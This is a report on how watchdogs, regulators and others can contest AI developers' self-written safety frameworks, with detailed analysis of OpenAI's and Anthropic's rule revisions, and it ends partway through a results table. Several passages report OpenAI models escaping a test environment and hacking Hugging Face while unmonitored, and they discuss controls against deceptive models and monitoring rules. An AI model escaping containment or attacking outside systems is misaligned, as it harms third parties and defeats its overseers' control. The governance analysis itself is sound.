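# How outsiders can challenge voluntary AI safety norms

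## What are voluntary AI safety norms, and what counts as challenging one from outside?

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of making three model releases without the risk ratings that its own safety rules call for (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance with the California law that requires it to follow those rules.

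OpenAI had written the rules itself and published them that May. Most AI risk management still relies on voluntary promises like these, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. A voluntary safety norm is a rule about safe AI development that a developer (a company that builds AI models) adopts, alone or with others, without being legally required to. It might commit the company to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, to stop training if the tests go badly, or to guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run.

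The word "voluntary" describes AI safety norms less neatly than it used to. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety rules and follow them, so OpenAI was no longer free to have no rules or to ignore the ones it had. It could still choose most of what they contained. Forlini reported that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made the same point to Fortune magazine, saying that companies pick their own rules and the law requires only that they follow them. Such rules are still voluntary norms in their content, even where the law requires companies to follow them.

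### Frameworks, pledges and codes

Norms reach the public in three main forms, which differ mostly in who writes the words.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer publicly states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023, lists twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Their names vary, with Anthropic's called a Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's a Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has two such documents. It calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and in May 2026 it added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices correspond to particular legal requirements. The Midas Project's September complaint concerns the Frontier Governance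 Framework, but OpenAI had assessed the models in the complaint under the Preparedness Framework.

In a joint pledge, several developers make the same promise at once, often at a government's invitation. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models, and four more joined later. Pledges tend to be short, and outsiders can easily check this one by looking for a framework on each company's website. By METR's count in December 2025, eight of the twenty had not published one. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made their own pledges through an industry alliance.

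A code of practice is a longer text, drafted outside any single company, that firms may sign. The main one is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025, which more than two dozen companies had signed by that December. Signing is optional, but the code helps companies comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding. Signatories also have less freedom in drafting their own rules. They still set their own risk tiers, for example, but the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above any the model has already reached.

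### How a framework works

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, describes the usual design as "if-then", meaning that if a model can do something dangerous, the developer takes a precaution it decided on in advance. OpenAI's rules on hacking are a useful example because its models reached both levels it had set during 2026.

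The "if" is a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the developer's obligations change. The Preparedness Framework sets two for each type of risk it tracks. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical one opens a new route with no ready precedent. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) explains the more specific definition of Critical for hacking. The model must be able either to find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

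OpenAI then tests the model against the threshold, and the results can be inconclusive. When it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI reported in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) that it had no definitive evidence of High capability in cybersecurity. It applied the High safeguards anyway because it could not rule the capability out. By September it had firmer results for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which it designated in *Path to Astra* as its first model at the Critical level.

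The High level requires OpenAI to tighten security, guard against misuse by customers, help cyber defenders, and protect against a model that deceives its developers during heavy internal use. The Critical level requires safeguards while the model is still in development, and OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

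Crossing a threshold does not determine whether a model is released, because the developer must still judge whether its safeguards have brought the remaining risk low enough. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as a separate threshold. A model rated Critical can therefore still be released. In November 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI makes such judgements itself, with input from an internal Safety Advisory Group. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism, at any developer, for validating a decision to accept risk before release.

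Not every framework has all these parts. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The frameworks also differ in what they require at the top risk level. In the 2025 versions, Meta committed to stopping development, whereas NVIDIA required a detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee. An outsider who wants to hold a company to its framework therefore has to start from that company's wording.

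### From promises to statutes

The main steps fit in a short list.

- July 2023: seven companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, make voluntary commitments to the White House on the safety and security of their models.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first framework. OpenAI follows before the end of the year with a trial version of its own.
- May 2024: developers sign the Seoul commitments.
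- 2025: the EU publishes its code of practice, and the matching part of the AI Act starts to apply in August. In September California enacts its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53.
- January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- January 2027: New York's RAISE Act takes effect. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

California, New York and Illinois have each passed laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam's *United States*. Tam says the federal government largely favours voluntary measures, including a new joint pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Congress had not passed its own statute by the end of November 2026. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would limit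 what states may demand of developers, but its sponsors were rewriting it to spare stricter state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

State laws of this type adopted a form of commitment that companies had invented and required them to honour it. Critics of a large developer in California can now allege that it has broken the law, whereas in 2023 they could allege only that it had broken a promise. The new allegation is much more serious and usually harder to prove.

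### Four things to dispute

An outside challenge is an objection to a norm by someone who does not work for the developer. The objection can concern what the norm says, how the company interprets it, whether the company followed it, or how the company changed it. Public arguments often conflate these, but distinguishing them is useful because they require different evidence.

Outsiders can object to what a framework says even if the company has not breached it. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for "loss of control", meaning AI systems that slip out of human direction. Bengio and colleagues note that frameworks generally give little attention to unlawful surveillance or non-consensual intimate imagery, and rarely set numerical risk limits like those used in aviation or nuclear power. A company can accept that these points are true and still think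 its framework is right.

Disputes over how to read a voluntary norm can depend on a few words. In February 2026 the Midas Project argued that GPT-5.3-Codex needed safeguards against a deceptive model once OpenAI rated it High for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous", as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). It said the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over extended periods. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity.

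A similar argument began in July, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several safety experts thought the attack showed that the models had crossed the Critical threshold. Johnston agreed, based on a plain reading of the threshold, but he conceded that it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and that the ones used against Hugging Face might not qualify.

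Once the reading of a norm is settled, whether a company kept it is a question of fact. Some of these facts are easy to check. Anyone can open the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra and see that they contain no risk tiers. The February case was harder because, even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to establish whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for long stretches. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and internal expert judgement, and said it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project could answer only with public benchmarks, on which an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the field in autonomous tasks.

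Critics can also challenge changes to a norm. Developers can generally revise their frameworks, using procedures that they also write. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. A critic may object that a revision weakens a promise, or that the company made it too late or without saying so. The February dispute was partly about this too. OpenAI set out its narrower reading in the system card for the model in dispute, and the Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It is hard to say whether a clarification released with the model interprets the old rule or replaces it.

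### Who counts as an outsider

The people who might raise such objections vary in how close they are to the company. Employees are closest and see the most, but they also depend on the developer for a living. They are insiders under the definition above, but they still matter to outside challenges because they are often the only people who could tell an outsider what happened.

Contracted evaluators come next. The developer engages them to test a model, and they see whatever their agreement provides. Bengio and colleagues observe that outside testing teams can find what internal teams miss, though limited access hinders them. Independent researchers have no agreement and usually work through the same product as any customer, so a developer that monitors for misuse may cut them off for probing a model's safeguards, even if they have good reasons. Watchdogs such as the Midas Project work largely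 from published documents. Members of the public can read those documents too, but few have the time or background to compare them.

People further along this scale have less access but tend to be more independent. The person best able to show that a company broke its word may therefore have the most to lose by doing so, and may need legal or contractual protection.

Some challengers do not fit on the scale. A business that a model has harmed may know something the developer does not, and public officials have powers that no watchdog has. In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards. It also recounts OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's spokesperson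 objected that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

### Five questions for any mechanism

A lawsuit, a whistleblower hotline and a complaint to a newspaper are all ways to challenge a norm, though they seem to have little in common. This report compares such mechanisms by asking the same five questions about each, starting with the Midas Project's September complaint, which reached the public through the press.

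1. Who may use it? Anybody can take a complaint to a journalist. Courts and agencies are choosier, and the right to bring a complaint before a given body and have it considered is called standing.
2. What can they see? The Midas Project had the framework and the system cards. That was enough for this complaint, which concerned something missing from public documents, and would not have been enough to check the quality of a test.
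3. Who decides? Nobody outside the company did. OpenAI pronounced itself compliant. When Fortune had asked the state attorney general's office about the February complaint, the office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.
4. Does the company owe a reasoned answer? It did not owe the press one. In February OpenAI explained how it read the disputed rule. In September it expressed confidence and described how its two frameworks relate, and Forlini still found it unclear why the tiers were missing.
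5. What remedy follows? Bad publicity, in the first instance. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but a watchdog's complaint in the press does not impose them.

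## Who writes the norms, and who can change them?

A developer that faces a complaint about its safety framework can answer the complaint, ignore it or rewrite the framework. People inside the company have almost complete control over any rewrite. Anthropic publishes its amendment procedure in some detail and OpenAI is partway through a rewrite, so these two companies give a fair idea of how much influence an outsider can have.

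### Anthropic's amendment procedure

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The officer is the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The board of directors approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

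Outsiders have no part in any of these steps. Anthropic does not have to show them a draft or hold a comment period, and it can satisfy the notice rule by publishing a new version on the day it takes effect. Revisions have also become more frequent. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last six months of that period. An outsider who objects to a change will usually be objecting to a rule that is already in force and that Anthropic may be about to replace.

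Besides drafting, the officer approves decisions about models, receives reports of possible breaches and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". If a critic disputes what a sentence means, the person who settles the dispute may well be the one who proposed the sentence. As a check, Anthropic lets staff report a breach to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and a board member receives any report about the officer's own conduct. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the reviewer does not judge whether the resulting decisions were good.

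The Trust is the nearest thing to an outside check. According to Anthropic's public log of revisions (2026), the Trust gained new powers with version 3.2 in April. It can ask for an external review of a Risk Report, Anthropic's periodic account of the dangers its models pose. It also approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic. However, a review that the Trust requests may be private, so the public might never learn what the reviewers found.

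Oddly, the Trust has more power over some decisions than over the rules behind them. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a model largely on the ground that it adds little to the danger rivals already create, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. But to change the policy, the board need only consult the Trust. On paper, then, the board could remove the Trust's veto against the Trust's wishes, although the Trust's role in choosing directors would presumably make this awkward.

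Outsiders sometimes get the text changed by pointing out problems in it, though Anthropic decides whether to act on their comments. After version 3.0 came out in February 2026, readers told Anthropic that one of its thresholds was ambiguous. Anthropic had placed it at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". That could mean that AI systems as a whole were improving twice as fast, or that researchers had become twice as productive. Five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic said it meant the first. It revised the threshold again in July to exclude a case where AI speeds up research dramatically but overall progress stays level because something else is slowing it down.

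Anthropic's own lapses have also led it to amend the policy. When it reviewed the policy's first year in October 2024, it reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The new version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had encouraged rushed testing, which is plausible, but it had the power to extend a deadline it had missed.

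### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the central role to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group oversees the framework and recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* placed that committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI also wrote there that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves it unclear which decisions must go to the group.

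Everyone in this chain is an OpenAI leader or a director, and the framework leaves them a lot to decide. An outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the standard for High-capability models "super vague" because it requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm without making clear how much assurance is enough. The advisory group and the leadership therefore decide much of what the rule requires when they apply it, without amending the framework.

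When OpenAI announced the April 2025 version of the text, it thanked "external researchers and industry peers" for their contributions. It consulted these outsiders by invitation, however, and a researcher it did not invite had no equivalent way to contribute.

The rewrite now under way began with OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. OpenAI cited the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It wanted a broader approach that would cover training as well as release and combine monitoring, security and alignment (the work of making a model behave as intended). Its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every use of models with tools. Constantin reports that no monitoring was running on the model that escaped. Chief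 scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI stressed that its new measures were part of a wider tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the breach.

OpenAI said in August that it intended "to involve external organizations" as its approach developed. It did not name any, or say whether they would comment on a draft or only hear the result. The rewritten framework does not appear to have been published by the end of November. On 1 September OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version to Astra. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about the risk a system poses. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use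 them. OpenAI said then that it was working on a framework to codify these practices, and by 18 November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

Meanwhile, OpenAI has announced many rules in blog posts. In August it said it now required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning (a kind of training by trial and error) and all evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as its Sol model. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In November it added that frontier training should run without live internet access.

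These rules are stricter than what they replaced, and many critics would welcome them, but it is hard to tell how firmly OpenAI has committed to them. In the August post, OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule as part of its "current implementation". If a critic learned that staff had let an alarm run for two hours and cited that post, OpenAI could reply that the implementation had since changed. A dated framework with a changelog would at least show which rule applied at the time.

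It is also unclear who does the groundwork for the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and spread the work across other teams. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic can amend its policy, and it used that power to withdraw the policy's central promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

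Until then, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy a model unless it had adequate safeguards. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, intending to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them. If Anthropic could not meet the standard for a dangerous model, it would have to stop, whatever its competitors did.

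Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other companies do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It also introduced Risk Reports, due every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Semafor covered the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

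Anthropic (2026) explained its reasons in a post published the same day. One was that risk was hard to measure. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

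Anthropic had also hoped that a company crossing a dangerous threshold would prompt governments and competitors to act, but it found that governments had moved slowly and that Washington cared more about competitiveness. Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels looked too difficult for a single company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report on protecting model weights by RAND, a research organisation, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

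This probably put pressure on the people applying the old rule. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and involved "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Much could depend on such a judgement, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to decide that its model falls just short. Anthropic says it took precautions in doubtful cases, and it published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 without conceding that the model had crossed the threshold.

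Anthropic had left ASL-4 and ASL-5 undefined, and it acknowledged that it could have made their definitions easy to meet. This would have kept the promise to pause in name only. Anthropic said it preferred to restructure the policy openly before its models reached those levels. This counts strongly in the company's favour, because outsiders can at least see that a promise has gone, whereas they might not have noticed a lenient definition of "adequate".

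Even so, the measurement problem is a reason to change how Anthropic judges thresholds, not to drop an unconditional commitment. For example, the company could be required to show that a model is safe when the tests are unclear. The RAND finding shows that the old rule might have forced Anthropic to stop for a long time. Whether it should have accepted such a long stop depends mostly on a further argument about competitors.

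Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one pauses and the others continue with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

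One good objection to the new policy is that careless developers may still set the pace. If a rival's poor safeguards release Anthropic from any duty to delay, the rival has in effect decided how fast Anthropic may go. Anthropic can reply that it will still be more careful than the rival and will keep its influence. There is some evidence for that influence. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later drew on the same ideas. But the policy they imitated included the promise to pause, and it is hard to know whether a weaker one would have had the same effect.

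The other objection draws on Anthropic's record. The company says the old policy forced it to build better safeguards, notably the classifiers (automated filters) that block requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. Staff built them because Anthropic needed them to comply with ASL-3. The Roadmap is supposed to preserve this pressure, and Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because the company has failed to reach it. A public goal may well motivate people, but missing one would cause some embarrassment, whereas failure to meet an ASL-3 requirement could have delayed a model.

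Events since February have not settled the disagreement. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work. So a leading developer can stop by itself, at least for a while. OpenAI also says the September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and now cites that as a reason for common standards. Neither pause lasted nearly as long as the one Anthropic feared, so they are little evidence of what happens to a company that stops for a year.

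### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic has kept the idea of pausing in some form. An appendix to the policy sets out what the company will do in three situations. Two concern "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

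| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What Anthropic then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
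| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, although this is the situation that worried it when it wrote version 3.0. It would still have to compare its safeguards with its competitors' in a Risk Report, explain why it thought the benefits justified the risks, and get approval from the board and the Trust if the comparison played a major role in the decision. It also says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. Readers of version 3.0 had asked about this, and version 3.1 says explicitly that Anthropic remains free to stop whenever it sees fit.

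The standards of evidence matter as much as the promises. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement. Both duties to delay begin only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so if it knows little about them, it will usually have no duty to delay. To prove a breach, an outsider would need to know what several companies were developing and what Anthropic believed about them, which hardly anyone outside the companies could know.

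OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism when the framework came out. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

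Suppose a rival releases a model that can help with serious cyberattacks and puts few restrictions on its use. OpenAI could reasonably argue that its own strict filters now prevent very little harm, because attackers will use the rival's model instead. But each company can make the same argument about the next. If several of them had clauses that let them loosen safeguards in response to a rival, standards could fall by a series of small steps, each of which looked harmless given the one before. OpenAI's conditions for loosening its safeguards would slow this down, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

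For a critic, though, OpenAI's clause has an advantage over Anthropic's appendix because OpenAI has to announce any adjustment. If it relaxed a safeguard on these grounds without saying so, it would breach the clause. Anthropic can decide that it lacks clear evidence of a lead without a comparable announcement, and readers would have to look for its reasoning in the next Risk Report.

### Norms that several companies share

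Both clauses exist because a company can't be sure its competitors will be as careful as it is. Joint norms are meant to solve this problem by binding everyone at once. Outsiders have had a larger role in some of these norms than in others.

Developers work out common terms among themselves in the Frontier Model Forum. Critics will therefore judge these companies' frameworks against a standard the companies themselves agreed on. Their technical knowledge is a good reason to involve them, but it is less clear that they should decide how much risk is acceptable to everyone else.

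President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of the six companies making the commitments (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary, so an outsider cannot sue a company merely for falling short of it.

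The Accord may still have had some effect. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the work supports its commitments under the Accord, "where we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". The Accord was probably only part of the reason for the agreements, because OpenAI had already worked with outside evaluators for years and was under pressure over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and each evaluator agree on what the evaluator will examine, but the evaluators have no vote on what the Accord or OpenAI's framework requires.

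OpenAI has since gone further and proposed a shared limit on AI itself. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for compatible national and international standards, common measurements, and common rules for reporting incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki made a more specific suggestion on 22 November. Developers would agree on limits, based partly on a measurement called perplexity, and promise not to cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

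Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability *p* to each piece of text that actually comes next, and the log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, so better predictions give a lower score. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among about 2.7 equally likely options. Pachocki wrote that a model at about 0.76 (2.1 options) began to solve open mathematics problems, and that OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68.

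A single number is appealing because it is harder to argue about than a phrase like "significantly increases the risk", and OpenAI published its own scores even though they help competitors. Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses. Developers use different test sets and training data, so their scores are not directly comparable. A model can become more capable by reasoning at length before it answers, with no change in its perplexity, and the score doesn't correspond neatly to particular tasks. Outsiders also can't rerun OpenAI's test without its help, because the figures come from text in its internal codebase. A common limit would need test data that no developer had trained on and that all of them, and ideally somebody independent of them, could use.

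OpenAI turned the idea into a company proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote the post, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that people can reliably monitor the model. Altman and Brockman gave no figure for any threshold and did not say who would check compliance. They also did not name another developer that had agreed, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.

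So far, this norm has one author. OpenAI accepts that this should change. It wrote that "society must answer" the question of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but did not suggest how. Anthropic has been a little more specific, arguing in its policy that third parties should probably decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case is good enough. It expects this may take the form of national regulation, and suggests that standards bodies and auditors could do some of the work voluntarily until then.

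## Can outsiders see what a revision changed?

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it listed twelve changes at the end of the new text. The list did not mention that OpenAI had stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular use. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected to this change. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, as Fortune reported, although he was happy overall that the company had updated the framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how fully developers report changes to their own frameworks, records this omission and many others.

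People can't object to a change they haven't noticed, and an auditor who later checks a company against its current framework will accept every earlier weakening as part of the standard. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers against 65 criteria and noted that some commitments seemed to have weakened "without clear justification". They also pointed out that without a changelog, outsiders can't tell whether a company is adapting its rules or loosening them.

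### What developers publish with a revision

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, found 19 occasions on which a developer replaced one labelled version of its framework with another. The developers explained these revisions in four ways:

- A marked-up text, or redline, shows every insertion and deletion. Only Anthropic publishes these, and it did so for five of its eight revisions.
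- An itemised list gives changes one by one. Developers published one with six revisions.
- A narrative account describes the revision in prose, usually in a blog post. Four revisions had one, including Anthropic's version 3.0.
- xAI published nothing to explain any of its four revisions.

An itemised list of changes can show critics at once what a company has loosened. In its 2026 list, Meta stated that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often a model could give dishonest answers in a particular test and adopted a general standard of acceptable risk instead, but readers had to find this change for themselves.

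Developers can also change a framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced at the same web address or under the same label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname. But by late March 2025 Meta had altered version 1.1 of its framework to cover only models that exceeded the current frontier, dropping those that matched it. Meta had also reworded the condition for withholding a model. Two people citing version 1.1 could therefore have been referring to different rules.

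Companies can also withdraw old versions. The changelog for Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework describes four versions, but Anthropic has removed the three earlier texts from the site that hosts the framework, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

Outsiders track some revisions themselves. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes Watchtower, a dashboard where the group records changes to companies' safety policies. Such records show that companies make some changes without announcing them, but not what share of all changes go unannounced.

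### How the silent revision rate works

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and analyzed those of the seven developers that had issued more than one version. The analysis traces 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted any statement that binds the developer to a practice as a commitment, whether the verb is "must" or "may".

Zhu coded each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, added, or relocated. A relocated commitment survives only in a companion document or a non-binding section. If a revision strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, Zhu coded it as weakened.

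A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what consequence follows. Rewording that leaves all of these the same is not material.

For each material change, Zhu then asked what a reader would learn from the developer's account alone. A change is announced if the reader would learn that the commitment changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account names the commitment or its general topic but omits the direction or substance. For example, Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. Its changelog described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A change is silent if the reader would learn nothing about it.

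The silent revision rate has a strict form, which treats partly announced changes as silent, and a lenient form, which does not. If M is the number of material changes, P the number partly announced and S the number silent, then:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

When Anthropic moved from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026, it made 86 material changes. It announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27. The strict rate, which counts every change that wasn't fully announced, is therefore (27 + 31) / 86, or 67%. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes Anthropic did not mention, is 27 / 86, or 31%.

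For example, Anthropic had promised to delete a model's weights in some circumstances as a security measure, but version 3.0 omits this promise. In its post, Anthropic didn't mention deletion but explained that it was replacing its old commitments with ones a single company could realistically meet. Zhu counts this change as announced, which is fairly generous to Anthropic.

The old policy also required a full assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. One test for this was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the computing resources behind a model that also accounts for better methods. Anthropic gave the new timetable for Risk Reports in its post but did not say that it had dropped the fourfold test. Zhu counts this change as partly announced.

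One of the unannounced changes concerned hacking. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but did not yet have a threshold. The list had one entry, the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic also promised to consult experts about this ability, test models for it and record any important results. Zhu found no promise to keep such a list in version 3.0, and no mention of its removal in Anthropic's account.

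Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy showing what changed in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). One might not have helped much, because the sections are almost entirely different from the previous version's, and the copy would mostly have shown the whole old document crossed out and the new one inserted. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published an outside explanation of the changes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

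### What Zhu found

For eight of the twelve pairs, the developer gave some account of the changes. Across these eight, the strict rate was 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) and the lenient rate was 30%. The difference means that for about a third of material changes, a reader would learn roughly which part of the framework had changed but not how.

| Revision | Account | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
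|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
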